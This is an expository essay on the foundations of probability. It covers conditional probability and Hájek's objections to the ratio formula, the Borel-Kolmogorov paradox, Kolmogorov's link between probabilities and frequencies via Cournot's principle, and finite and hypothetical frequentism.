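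Multiplying both sides of the ratio formula by P(B) gives the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B)

In the example, the first toss lands heads with probability 6/8. Given that, the second lands heads with probability 5/6. The product is 5/8, the total weight of the two HH outcomes.

The multiplication rule also holds with A and B exchanged, so P(B) × P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' theorem:

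P(A given B) = P(A) × P(B given A) / P(B)

To find the denominator, one usually splits B among hypotheses A₁, …, Aₙ, exactly one of which is true. The events "B and A₁", "B and A₂" and so on exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to P(B). Applying the multiplication rule to each gives the theorem on total probability, which the previous section used for an infinite list of cases:

P(B) = P(A₁) × P(B given A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(B given Aₙ)

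For the coins, the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the coin is two-headed, given two heads, is then (1/2 × 1) / (5/8) = 4/5, as before.

Kolmogorov also noted that, for a fixed condition B, conditional probabilities satisfy his axioms. None is negative, E has probability 1 given B, and the addition rule holds. Every theorem about probabilities therefore has a conditional version.

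### Definition or analysis

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula is not a definition of conditional probability. A mathematician can legitimately introduce P(A | B) as shorthand for the ratio, but people read the symbol as "the probability of A given B", an idea they had long before 1933. Anyone who thinks rain is likely given the clouds overhead is using it. Philosophers who call the formula a definition still rely on ordinary judgments about conditional probability, for example in their theories of evidence or of the word "if".

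Hájek therefore treats the formula as an analysis, an attempt to state what an existing concept amounts to. An analysis fails if the concept clearly applies in cases the analysis can't handle. He accepts that whenever P(A and B) and P(B) have exact values and P(B) is not zero, the conditional probability must equal their ratio, so he has no quarrel with the calculation about the coins. His counterexamples are conditions whose probability is zero, infinitesimal, imprecise or missing. (Infinitesimals would remove the zeros, but he objects that nobody can specify a particular one.)

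### Conditions with probability zero

If the set of outcomes is uncountable, the ratio formula leaves some conditional probabilities undefined. Hájek proves that, under every probability measure on such a set, uncountably many events either have probability 0 or are assigned no probability. His proof takes an uncountable collection of mutually exclusive events. Only countably many of them can have positive probability, for the same reason that only countably many outcomes can have positive weight.

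The ratio formula is undefined when the condition has probability 0, but for a discrete measure on a countable set we can remove this gap. By countable additivity, the outcomes with weight 0 have total probability 0, so we can delete them without changing the probability of any event. Every non-empty event that remains has positive probability and can serve as a condition. This doesn't work for a spinner's dial, where every point has probability 0 and deleting them would remove the whole dial.

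Hájek thinks that outcomes can matter for conditional probability even after they have been ruled out. Someone who learns that a die landed odd gives "even" probability 0, so the ratio formula gives 0/0 for the probability of "even" given "even". Hájek holds that this probability is still 1, because every possible proposition guarantees itself. He gives a similar example about chance. In a deterministic world, a false proposition about tomorrow already has chance 0, so if no eclipse is coming, the formula leaves the chance of an eclipse, given that one occurs, undefined. Hájek objects that an analysis of a concept should not depend on whether the world is deterministic.

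Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities* (2019), rejects these examples because the condition is already ruled out, and nobody revises beliefs, tests hypotheses or makes plans by conditioning on something they are certain is false. He contrasts them with the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which makes sense because we allow that we might be wrong about Oswald. His argument is a good answer to the die example, where a conditional probability of 1 would have no use. It does not cover a condition that has probability 0 but may still turn out to be true, such as the spinner stopping at one exact point. Easwaran considers such cases the strongest against the formula.

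### Joe's coin

Some conditions have only an imprecise probability. A person may have no exact credence that the Democrats will win the next US presidential election, and still be exactly 50% confident that an unrelated coin will land heads, given a Democratic win. One can represent this person by a set of probability measures, one for each way of making the opinion precise, and the ratio is 1/2 in all of them. Hájek replies that this is no longer the ratio analysis, and that it is circular, because the person's conditional opinions help determine which measures belong in the set. The circularity is a problem for reducing conditional probability to unconditional probability, but not for calculating.

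Hájek puts more weight on conditions that have no probability at all. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2. But we can't say how probable it is that Joe tosses it fairly, because we don't know who he is or whether he likes tossing coins. If tossing is his free choice, it may not have a chance either. The ratio formula then can't give us the 1/2, because both its numerator and its denominator are missing.

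One reply is that, without any information, we should give "Joe tosses" probability 1/2. But the same reasoning gives 1/2 to "Joe tosses while whistling *Waltzing Matilda*" and 1/2 to "Joe tosses while singing *The Star-Spangled Banner*". He can't do both at once, so this would leave no probability for his not tossing. Another reply is that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms. If two children balance on a seesaw, we know the ratio of their weights is 1 without knowing either weight. Hájek answers that the children do have weights, whereas Joe's toss may have no probability, known or unknown.

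He also describes how a free agent could prevent a frequency from settling. Suppose the agent tosses a coin on one day and skips the next, then tosses for two days and skips two, then tosses for four and skips four, and so on. The share of days with a toss keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/2, but the share of heads among the days with a toss can still settle at 1/2.

Easwaran suggests that some such conditions belong to the background of a probability and are not events. This fits Kolmogorov's procedure, which starts with a set of repeatable conditions and then lists the outcomes. If the conditions are a fair toss by Joe and the outcomes are heads and tails, then 1/2 is an unconditional probability, and the toss itself needs no probability. Similarly, people deciding whether to smoke can use one measure for smoking and another for not smoking, and compare the risk of lung cancer without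 estimating how likely they are to smoke. On this view, Hájek is right that these probabilities aren't ratios, but each measure still satisfies Kolmogorov's axioms. Physicists face a similar choice with the settings of quantum measurements, which a later section discusses.

### A random point on a sphere

Suppose someone picks a point at random from the surface of a sphere, so that the probability of each region is its share of the surface area. The area of a band between two latitudes is proportional to its height along the polar axis. The band within 30 degrees of the equator covers half the sphere's height, because the sine of 30 degrees is 1/2, so it has probability 1/2.

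We now learn that the point lies on one particular meridian, a line from pole to pole. A line has no area, so this condition has probability 0. There are two natural ways to calculate the probability that the point lies within 30 degrees of the equator:

- **Thin lunes.** A lune is the slice between two meridians, shaped like the peel of an orange segment. It is widest at the equator and tapers towards the poles. However thin it is, half of its area lies within 30 degrees of the equator, so as it shrinks to a single meridian the answer stays at 1/2.
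- **Strips of constant width.** Of the 180 degrees from pole to pole, 60 lie within 30 degrees of the equator. As a strip around the meridian narrows, the answer tends to 1/3. We get the same answer if we assume that every position along the meridian is equally probable.

Émile Borel posed this problem, now known as the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox. Someone who measures the longitude to the nearest second learns that the point lies in a lune, and the ratio formula gives 1/2. Someone who finds that the point lies within a kilometre of the meridian learns that it lies in a strip, and the formula gives very nearly 1/3. These answers are compatible because they condition on different regions, and they conflict only when both regions shrink to the same line.

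Myrvold (2014) shows in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that the same problem arises without a sphere, for a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1. If we learn that the number is either 1/4 or 3/4, the two seem equally probable. But this is the same as learning that its square root is either 1/2 or about 0.866, and the square root is about 1.73 times as likely to fall within a small distance of 0.866 as within the same distance of 1/2. If we condition on the square root lying in one of two equal intervals around these values and then shrink the intervals, the probability that it lies in the one around 1/2 tends to about 0.37, which gives the original number the same probability of being 1/4.

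### Conditioning on a decomposition

Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on "an isolated given hypothesis" with probability 0 is inadmissible. The condition must belong to a decomposition, a division of all the outcomes into mutually exclusive events called cells. The conditional probability of an event A is then a rule that assigns a number to each cell. For any collection of cells that forms an event with positive probability, the probability-weighted average of their numbers must equal the probability of A given that event, as computed by the ratio formula. Kolmogorov used a theorem of Nikodym to prove that such a rule always exists.

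On the sphere, if the decomposition consists of the meridians, the number for the band has to average 1/2 over the whole surface. Giving every meridian 1/3 would make the average 1/3, so that rule fails. Giving every meridian 1/2 works for the whole sphere and for every lune. (The poles lie on all the meridians, but we can leave them out because they have probability 0.)

The same line can belong to several decompositions. For example, we can ask how probable it is that a point on a complete circle through both poles lies within 30 degrees of the equator.

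| Decomposition that contains the circle | Probability |
|---|---|
| All the great circles through the two poles | 1/2 |
| All the circles parallel to this one | 1/3 |
| All the great circles through the two points where this one crosses the equator | 0.13 |

The last row follows from moving the poles. The parts of the circle near the old equator are now close to the new poles, where the lunes are narrow.

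Kolmogorov's theory determines these conditional probabilities only up to exceptions with a total probability of 0. Any single meridian has probability 0, so we could change the conditional probability given that meridian to 0.9 without changing any average. On the sphere, requiring the conditional probability to vary smoothly from place to place gives a unique answer, but Easwaran knows of no requirement that works in general.

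The theory can also produce an improper conditional distribution, which assigns a condition a probability below 1 given that same condition. Textbooks usually replace the decomposition by a σ-field of events that the new information settles. Suppose a number is picked uniformly between 0 and 1 and this σ-field consists of the countable sets and their complements. These all have probability 0 or 1, so the averaging rule holds if we leave the probability of every event unchanged, whatever we learn. But {0.3} belongs to the σ-field, and the probability that the number is 0.3, given that it is 0.3, would then be 0.

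Easwaran answers that this σ-field doesn't represent learning the exact number. Anyone who learns the number also learns whether it is below 1/2, but the event that it is below 1/2 isn't in the σ-field. He would instead use every event in the original event space that is a union of cells, which is all of them when each cell is a single number. As long as countably many events generate this larger σ-field, almost every cell has probability 1 given itself. Easwaran argues that any decomposition a human mind can grasp meets this condition.

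### Popper's and Rényi's axioms

Hájek would rather start with conditional probability and treat the unconditional probability of A as its probability given something that is certain. Karl Popper had written axioms of this kind in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Popper Functions* lists six conditions for a function that gives a number to every pair of propositions:

1. At least one of the numbers is not 1.
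2. P(A given A) = 1.
3. P(A given B and C) = P(A given C and B).
4. P(A and B given C) = P(B and A given C).
5. P(A given B) + P(not A given B) = 1, unless every proposition has probability 1 given B.
6. P(A and B given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

Axiom 5 needs its exception because everything has probability 1 given a contradiction. If C is certain, axiom 6 becomes the multiplication rule, and the ratio formula follows whenever P(B) is above zero. If P(B) is 0, axiom 6 reduces to 0 = 0 and allows many values for the conditional probability, but axiom 2 still makes P(B given B) equal to 1.

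Alfréd Rényi's axioms, published in 1955, stay closer to Kolmogorov's. Rényi keeps a σ-field of events and selects some of them as admissible conditions:

1. P(A given B) is never negative, and P(B given B) = 1.
2. For each admissible condition, the probabilities are countably additive.
3. Popper's axiom 6 holds whenever C and "B and C" are both admissible.

These axioms allow a limited version of the fair lottery on the whole numbers. Let the admissible conditions be the finite, non-empty sets of tickets, and let P(A given B) be the share of the tickets in B that also belong to A. Given that the winning ticket is 7 or 8, each has probability 1/2. Given that it is at most 10, the probability that it is even is 1/2. The set of all tickets isn't an admissible condition, so no ticket needs an unconditional probability, and we don't have to say what such probabilities would add up to. But the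 event that the winning ticket is even has no unconditional probability either.

Neither system handles Joe's coin well. Popper's functions assign a number to every pair of propositions, including "Joe tosses" given something certain, so his toss must have a probability. Rényi's system can leave the toss without a probability, but only by excluding the set of all outcomes from the admissible conditions, because every event has a probability given any admissible condition. No event then has an unconditional probability.

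Lyon (2014), in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, finds that gaps also remain for people who regard chances as causal tendencies. They face Humphreys' paradox, the problem that Bayes' theorem seems to require chances of causes given their effects. They can solve it by adopting Rényi's axioms and denying that tendencies run backwards in time. Lyon argues that the paradox is a special case of a more general problem, which this solution does not fix.

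### One number for each condition

Popper's functions give each pair of propositions a single number, without reference to a decomposition. On the sphere, a function that is uniform along each meridian would give the band probability 1/3 on every meridian, although the band has probability 1/2 overall. A person with these probabilities knows in advance that learning the longitude will reduce their confidence from 1/2 to 1/3, whatever the longitude. They are in the same position as Anna with her ticket, except that the unconditional measure is countably additive. Easwaran argues that Kolmogorov's dependence on a decomposition is the less serious problem.

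Jay Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1986 that a statistician who is told that an event has occurred must be able to work out the new probabilities from that event alone. Easwaran replies with a puzzle about three prisoners, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner 3 asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names prisoner 1. If prisoner 3 conditions on "prisoner 1 will die", his chance of survival seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the guard could have answered either "prisoner 1" or "prisoner 2". Suppose he picks at random when both will die. Then the probability that prisoner 3 survives and the guard names prisoner 1 is 1/6, and the probability that prisoner 3 dies and the guard names prisoner 1 is 1/3. Prisoner 3's probability of survival, given the guard's answer, is therefore still 1/3.

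The puzzle shows that it matters which answers the guard could have given, but it is not quite parallel to the sphere. "Prisoner 1 will die" and "the guard names prisoner 1" are different events, and the ratio formula gives the right answer for each. On the sphere, the circle is the same set of points in all three decompositions, and Easwaran accepts that the conditional probabilities differ even for people who know this. His better argument is that uses of conditional probability already involve decompositions, such as the possible results of an experiment, the hypotheses a scientist compares, or the actions open to a person making a decision.

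Myrvold defends the more modest position of leaving most of these probabilities undefined, since he considers them "more trouble than they are worth". Statisticians seem to need some of them, such as the probability of heads given that a coin's bias towards heads is exactly 0.6, even though every exact bias has probability 0. Myrvold replies that the function giving 0.6 for a bias of 0.6, and likewise for other biases, can be just a tool for calculation. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, averaging the function over the biases between 0.5 and 0.7 gives 0.6, the probability of heads given that the bias lies in that range. This condition has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies.

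Myrvold also warned that the "obvious" answers rely on symmetries that someone has chosen to impose, and that these can conflict with countable additivity. Suppose we learn that the random point lies on the equator at a longitude that is a rational fraction of a full turn. If rotating the sphere by such a fraction must not change the conditional probabilities, these countably many points all have the same probability. Countable additivity rules this out, just as it rules out a fair lottery on the whole numbers. Myrvold did not know whether conditional probabilities that respect every rotation of the sphere exist for all its measurable sets, even without countable additivity. He asked philosophers who take them for granted to prove that they exist and, if there are several versions, to say which one they mean.

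## Practical certainty: how Kolmogorov tied probabilities to experiments

The axioms and the ratio formula turn some probabilities into others, but they don't predict how a coin will land. Kolmogorov made that connection in the two pages of his 1933 book that he let mathematicians skip. For repeatable conditions one may assume, "under certain conditions, which we shall not discuss here", that an event has a probability with two properties:

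- **Principle A.** If someone repeats the conditions a large number of times, one can be practically certain that the event's frequency (the share of trials in which it happens) will differ only slightly from its probability.
- **Principle B.** If the probability is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not happen in a single trial.

He put no numbers on "large", "slightly" or "very small".

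### From frequencies to the axioms

Kolmogorov used principle A to justify his first five axioms. Suppose that 1,000 rolls of a die give 170 ones and 158 twos. The frequencies are 0.170 and 0.158, and the frequency of "one or two" is their sum, 0.328, because no roll is both a one and a two. Axiom V requires probabilities to add in the same way. Frequencies are also never negative (Axiom III), and an event that must happen has frequency 1 (Axiom IV).

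Frequencies add exactly, but principle A makes them only approximately equal to probabilities. Kolmogorov wrote only that the addition rule seems appropriate, but the argument can be taken a little further. Suppose the probabilities of "one" and "two" added up to 0.01 more than the probability of "one or two". Over enough rolls, all three frequencies would almost certainly come within 0.003 of their probabilities. Since the frequencies add exactly, the gap could then be at most 0.009, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out any other gap, however small.

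The argument is weaker for Axioms I and II, which Kolmogorov simply said one may usually assume. The frequencies of two events can each converge while the frequency of both occurring together does not, as can happen with the limiting densities of sets of whole numbers. Kolmogorov also did not think that every uncertain event has a probability. In a 1951 encyclopedia article that Shafer and Vovk quote, he called the existence of a definite probability a hypothesis that people must verify or justify in each case.

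### Cournot's principle

Principle B is much older than Kolmogorov's book. In 1713 Jacob Bernoulli proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, an event's frequency will very probably be close to its probability. He proposed treating such a high probability as "moral certainty", which would let one estimate the event's probability from its observed frequency. The naturalist Buffon later counted a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as moral certainty.

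In 1843, the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot held that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but that this is physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. He also claimed that we can learn about the world from probability theory only because we rule out such events. Cournot's principle, a name that came into use after the Second World War, is the claim that an event picked out beforehand won't happen if its probability is tiny or zero.

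Émile Borel later called Cournot's principle "the only law of chance". He suggested ignoring probabilities below 10⁻⁶ in human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Paul Lévy, another French mathematician, thought the principle was the only bridge between probability theory and reality. By Bernoulli's theorem, a large gap between frequency and probability is very improbable in a long series. Cournot's principle then rules out such a gap, so principle A seems to follow from principle B. For Lévy, a probability was therefore a physical constant like a length or a weight, measured by frequencies.

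Shafer and Vovk distinguish this strong form of the principle from a weak form, under which very improbable events happen only rarely in repeated trials. The weak form implies only that frequencies are usually close to probabilities. A statistician with a single series of observations needs to know that this series is one of the usual ones. Kolmogorov wrote in 1956 that assuming so is reasonable only if there is some reason to think the case has no special features.

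### The law of large numbers

Kolmogorov proved Bernoulli's theorem, now called the law of large numbers, with Pafnuty Chebyshev's inequality. Let an event have probability p in each of n independent trials, and let ε be the largest error we will accept.

1. Score each trial 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The average squared difference is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).
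2. The frequency is the average of the n scores, so its difference from p is the sum of the n separate differences, divided by n. When we square that sum, the products that involve two different trials average out to zero, because the trials are independent. Only the n squares remain, and the average squared difference of the frequency is p(1 − p)/n.
3. Let q be the probability that the frequency misses p by more than ε. These cases alone contribute at least q × ε² to the average squared difference, so q is at most p(1 − p)/(nε²).
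4. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. So q is at most 1/(4nε²), whatever p is.

For 10,000 tosses of a coin and an error of 0.02, the bound is 1/(4 × 10,000 × 0.0004) = 1/16 = 0.0625. The frequency of heads is therefore within 0.02 of the probability of heads with probability at least 93.75%, which most people would not call practical certainty. But the bound is crude, since for a fair coin the true probability of a larger error is about 1 in 16,000. With a million tosses, even the bound is below 1 in 1,000.

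### Is principle A redundant?

To derive principle A from this theorem, one has to apply principle B to the event "the frequency misses p by more than 0.02". That event isn't a possible result of one toss. It belongs to a larger experiment made up of 10,000 tosses, whereas Kolmogorov's conditions describe a single trial. Vovk considers four reasons why Kolmogorov might have kept both principles:

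- **Principle B may not apply to the larger experiment.** Vovk thinks that this would restrict the use of probability theory too severely.
- **The trials may not be independent.** If a machine makes every toss repeat the first, each toss still has probability 1/2 of heads, but the frequency of heads is always 0 or 1.
- **A model may become less accurate as the number of trials grows.** Suppose a coin's true probability of heads is 0.501 and our model puts it at 0.5. Nobody would notice in a few tosses. Over a hundred million tosses, the model makes it practically certain that the frequency will stay below 0.5005, and it almost certainly won't.
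- **Principle A tells us how to measure probabilities and motivates the axioms.** Vovk finds this explanation the most convincing. Kolmogorov's original title for the section was "Empirical Justification of the Axioms".

The last explanation also avoids circular reasoning. The proof of the law of large numbers uses the addition rule, so anyone who derives principle A from the law cannot then use principle A to justify the addition rule. Lévy avoided this problem by deriving his rules from equally likely cases, where the addition rule follows from counting. Kolmogorov started from frequencies, so he needed principle A before he had any theorems. For independent trials, the law of large numbers then serves as a check that his two principles agree.

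### A lottery with a thousand tickets

If one of a thousand tickets will win, any given ticket loses with probability 0.999. Someone who counts this as practical certainty will be practically certain of each ticket that it will lose, yet they know that one will win. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

Kolmogorov's first remark on his two principles removes this difficulty. If two statements are each practically certain, then so is their conjunction, though slightly less so. Here the probability that tickets 1 and 2 both lose is 0.998. But when there are very many such statements, the practical certainty of each implies nothing about whether they are all true. The probability that the first 500 tickets all lose is only 1/2.

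The remark also limits principle A. In a series of 10,000 fair tosses, the frequency of heads differs from 1/2 by more than 0.02 about once in 16,000 times, so one can be practically certain that this won't happen in a particular series. Among 100,000 such series, however, it will happen in about six, and it is practically certain to happen in at least one.

For a similar reason, principle B covers only events that someone has named in advance. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and one of these sequences is bound to occur. If we could name the event afterwards, every result would refute the claim that the coin is fair. If someone writes down a sequence first and the coin then produces it, we have good reason to suspect a trick. (In the 1960s Kolmogorov's work on random sequences suggested a substitute for naming the event in advance, which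 is that it have a short description.)

Shafer and Vovk note that, with this condition, the strong form of Cournot's principle gives a direct basis for statistical tests. We choose an event that a hypothesis makes very improbable, and reject the hypothesis if the event happens. Snow's test of the alpha-particle counts follows this pattern, and his result of 17% gave him no reason to reject the Poisson weights.

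### An event of probability zero in a long series

Kolmogorov's second remark is harder to accept. By principle B, an event of probability 0 is practically certain not to happen in a single trial, but he added that it may still happen in a sufficiently long series of trials. By principle A, its frequency must then be very small, and he gave the example of 1/n, or one occurrence in n trials.

The remark contradicts the axioms if the number of trials is fixed in advance. The probability that an event happens in at least one of n trials is at most the sum of its probabilities in the separate trials, which is 0 if each of them is 0. This holds whether or not the trials are independent. With countable additivity the same is true of an endless series, so the remark also contradicts Axiom VI.

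Vovk proved that it is nevertheless consistent with Axioms I to V, provided that nobody limits the number of trials beforehand. One of his examples amounts to running the fair lottery on the whole numbers through time:

1. Take a finitely additive lottery in which every whole number has probability 0 of being drawn, and draw a number k.
2. Let the event happen on trial k and on no other trial.
3. The event happens on trial 7 only if k is 7, which has probability 0. The same goes for every other trial.
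4. The event happens within the first million trials only if k is at most a million, which also has probability 0. Any other fixed number gives the same result.
5. Some number is certain to be drawn, so the event happens at some point with probability 1.

Someone who stops as soon as the event occurs has seen it once in k trials, so Kolmogorov's frequency is 1/k. Vovk shows that the trials are even independent, in the sense that the product rule holds for any finite number of them. No one can construct the lottery explicitly, as with other finitely additive measures of this kind.

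This makes the remark consistent, but no experiment could support it. Vovk's measure gives any result of a fixed number of trials the same probability as a measure on which the event never happens. A person who believed in Vovk's measure would be in a similar position to Anna with her lottery ticket, certain that the event won't happen in the next million or billion trials but also certain that it will happen eventually.

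A simpler reading is that "probability zero" was shorthand for a very small probability. An event with a probability of one in a billion will probably occur in ten billion trials. Borel and his French colleagues treated zero as an idealization of very small probabilities, but Vovk doubts that someone as rigorous as Kolmogorov would have. The second Russian edition (1974) softened the remark and dropped the example of 1/n.

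### What "practically certain" means

Critics of Cournot's principle objected that improbable events do happen. The Austrian mathematician Emanuel Czuber rejected moral certainty for this reason. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries accepted Bernoulli's theorem, but thought it showed only that a large gap between frequency and probability is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of heads.

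If "practically certain" means "has a probability close to 1", then principle A explains probability in terms of probability and can't serve as a definition. We can avoid this circularity by treating practical certainty as a decision to act as though an event won't happen, accepting that we will occasionally be wrong. But whether we can safely ignore an event depends on the stakes as well as its probability. For example, people insure their houses against fire even though a fire is very unlikely in any given year.

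Kolmogorov seems to have accepted that the idea has no exact definition. In a 1939 letter to Maurice Fréchet, translated by Shafer and Vovk, he described a theory based on "very large" finite series and "approximately" stable frequencies. He wrote that nobody can define these notions purely mathematically, but that only this theory reflects experience truthfully. The axioms get their practical value directly from it. Some vagueness in a bridge principle is no great defect, since measurements of length also rely on a judgment that a ruler is straight enough. The problem is that here the vague term seems to be the concept we want to connect to the world.

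Bruno de Finetti agreed that one should act as if a very improbable event won't happen, but considered this a tautology. If a probability is a person's degree of belief, then someone who gives an event a tiny probability already expects it not to happen. On this view the principle is true but no longer connects probabilities to anything outside the person's mind. It can make that connection only if the probabilities come from somewhere else, such as a physical theory that could turn out to be wrong.

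### Events that happen only once

Kolmogorov's account starts from repeatable conditions, so it gives no probability to the proposition that a particular suspect is guilty. He could accept this, since he never claimed that every uncertain event has a probability. A harder case is the path of a single process through time, such as the history of a market. Mathematicians assign probabilities to whole paths, but often only one path occurs and nobody can repeat the process. Shafer and Vovk think this is one reason Kolmogorov's two pages had so little influence. The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér restated both principles in a 1946 textbook, and Shafer and Vovk know of no other textbook that did.

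One could reply that a market is made up of many short steps that resemble one another. Kolmogorov's 1931 work on such processes began with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which one can test by starting repeatedly from the same state. This requires deciding which states count as the same.

### Probabilities as predictions of models

That decision is central to Höltgen's *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, in which someone reduces a situation to a few features, such as temperature and air pressure, and feeds these into a model that returns a number. When Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up a rate. Doctors who used other features could have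 given a different number.

Even a roulette wheel fits this account. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted the results better than the usual equal probabilities, and they used it successfully in casinos. The equal probabilities were based on a description of the wheel that left out useful information.

Höltgen's test for such numbers is calibration. A set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of predicted events that occur. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, the predictions are calibrated if it rains on exactly three of them. The events don't have to be repetitions of one experiment. Ten forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% add up to 5.5, so many such sets are calibrated together if an average of 5.5 events occur per set.

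Calibration leads to Axioms III to V by an argument close to Kolmogorov's:

- A set of negative predictions adds up to less than 0, but the number of events that occur can't be negative.
- If we add a certain event to a calibrated set, the count rises by 1, so the set stays calibrated only if the prediction for that event is 1.
- Suppose a calibrated set contains separate predictions for "one" and "two" on the same roll of a die. If we replace them with a single prediction for "one or two", the count doesn't change, so the new prediction must equal the sum of the old ones.

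Both arguments rest on the fact that counts add. Höltgen's version doesn't require unlimited repetition and applies to finite sets of different events. But it shows only that a forecaster who breaks the axioms will be miscalibrated on specially chosen sets. He presents it as one reason to follow the axioms rather than a proof that everyone must.

Calibration is also useful for decisions. Suppose that getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and that carrying one in the rain is no trouble. On average, it is then better to take the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, for example, then no other cut-off would do better over the whole period. But calibration isn't enough to make a forecast good. Someone who predicts the average rate of rain every day can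 be calibrated and still give no help in telling wet days from dry ones.

Past calibration doesn't guarantee future calibration, which is a difficulty for Höltgen's account as it was for Kolmogorov's. Höltgen offers a theorem that if a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average over a large collection of cases, then at most 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases will show an average error below 0.05. So if a method that bad overall did well on 500 cases, those cases would be a very unusual sample. The theorem only counts samples, so it doesn't presuppose any probabilities. But to conclude that our own sample is not one of the unusual ones, we need a reason to think that nothing special selected it, which Kolmogorov had also asked for in 1956.

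The two accounts differ most over what a probability is. Kolmogorov, like Lévy, thought that a probability belongs to the experimental conditions and that repeated trials measure it. Höltgen thinks there is no true probability to measure, and that two methods can give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. This view suits medical risks, where doctors choose which features to record. It is less convincing for polonium atoms, since nobody knows of a feature that would improve on the usual prediction. Höltgen answers that probabilities look objective when they remain stable as we add information. Someone who believes in chance can accept this and still ask why the atoms' probabilities are so stable.

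## Relative frequency

Anyone who thinks polonium atoms have real chances must say what those chances are. Frequencies are the natural candidate, since experimenters measure chances by counting. Kolmogorov's principle A states only that a frequency is practically certain to come close to a probability, but frequentists identify the two. Finite frequentism equates an event's chance with its share of the trials that actually take place. Hypothetical frequentism equates it with the share the event would approach if the trials went on forever.

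### Counting actual trials

Finite frequentism easily satisfies all six axioms. After n trials, each outcome gets a weight equal to the number of times it occurred, divided by n. The weights are not negative, they add up to 1, and an event's frequency is the sum of the weights of its outcomes, so the frequencies form a discrete measure. Countable additivity holds because n trials produce at most n different outcomes.

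If chances are relative frequencies in a finite run of n trials, they can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. But if someone drops a needle at random on a floor whose boards are twice as wide as the needle is long, the needle crosses a crack with probability 1/π. Since 1/π is irrational, no finite run can give the needle this chance. Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, points out that this puts finite frequentism in conflict with quantum physics, which predicts irrational probabilities.

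Defining probability as relative frequency in a finite run also causes a problem for independence. Suppose that A happens in a of 101 trials and B in b of them, where a and b are between 1 and 100. If A and B are independent, they happen together in ab/101 trials. But 101 is prime and divides neither a nor b, so ab/101 is not a whole number. No two such events can therefore be independent in a run of 101 trials, although they can be in a run of 100. Yet whether two coins influence each other surely doesn't depend on how many times they are tossed.

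Hájek (1996), in *“Mises redux” — Redux*, collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. Three problems that he has pressed seem especially hard to answer:

- **Single trials.** If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, however the coin was shaped. If nobody ever tosses it, there is no frequency at all.
- **Regrouping.** One can count a thousand tosses as a single trial of a thousand-toss experiment. The sequence that actually came up then has frequency 1, and nobody wants to say that it had chance 1.
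- **Misleading runs.** A fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten, just as a faulty thermometer can show the wrong temperature. If the chance is the frequency, a run can never mislead.

Longer runs do not lessen the last problem. By the usual calculation, the probability that a fair coin gives exactly 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses is only about 0.8%, but under finite frequentism a coin with chance 1/2 must give exactly that number.

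Vervoort replies on the frequentist's behalf that experimenters check a predicted probability only to within some margin of error, and a fraction can come as close to 1/π as anyone likes. This is a fair answer to the charge of contradicting physics, but it changes the definition. If the theory says 1/π and the frequency only approximates it, the frequency measures the chance but isn't identical to it. On single trials, Vervoort replies that a probability belongs to a repeatable experiment and never to one toss or one atom. That works for polonium, since there are many similar atoms. For the melted coin, he needs only that someone could have repeated the toss under the same conditions. But that appeals to trials that never happened, which abandons finite frequentism. The philosopher Jer Steeger describes Hájek's case as a choice between finite and hypothetical frequentism. Hájek gave fifteen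 arguments against each.

### Von Mises's collectives

Richard von Mises gave hypothetical frequentism its mathematical form in 1919, starting from what he called a collective. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014) quotes his definition of a collective as "a mass phenomenon or a repetitive event", or any long series of observations, in which we have good reason to think that the frequencies would tend to a limit. That limit is the probability. The frequency tends to p if, for any margin of error, there is a trial after which the frequency always stays within that margin of p.

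A collective must meet two conditions:

1. The frequency of each possible result tends to a limit.
2. The limit stays the same in every endless subsequence that a place selection picks out. A place selection is a rule that decides whether to include a trial from its number and the results before it, without using its own result.

The second condition excludes sequences such as heads, tails, heads, tails and so on. The frequency of heads tends to 1/2, but among the odd-numbered trials it is 1, and a gambler who bet on heads in only those trials would always win. Von Mises thought of randomness as the impossibility of such gambling systems.

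Critics asked which rules count. If any list of trial numbers is a rule, then one list contains exactly the trials that land heads, so no coin that lands both ways often enough can pass. Abraham Wald showed that for any countable set of rules there are infinitely many collectives. For a fair coin, this follows from the strong law of large numbers. Each rule selects another series of fair tosses, whose frequency of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1. By countable additivity, the sequences that fail at least one rule have total probability 0, so almost every sequence passes.

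Limits of frequencies satisfy most of the axioms for the same reason that finite frequencies do. If A and B exclude each other, the frequency of "A or B" after every trial is the sum of their frequencies. When those frequencies have limits, the limit for "A or B" is therefore the sum of their limits.

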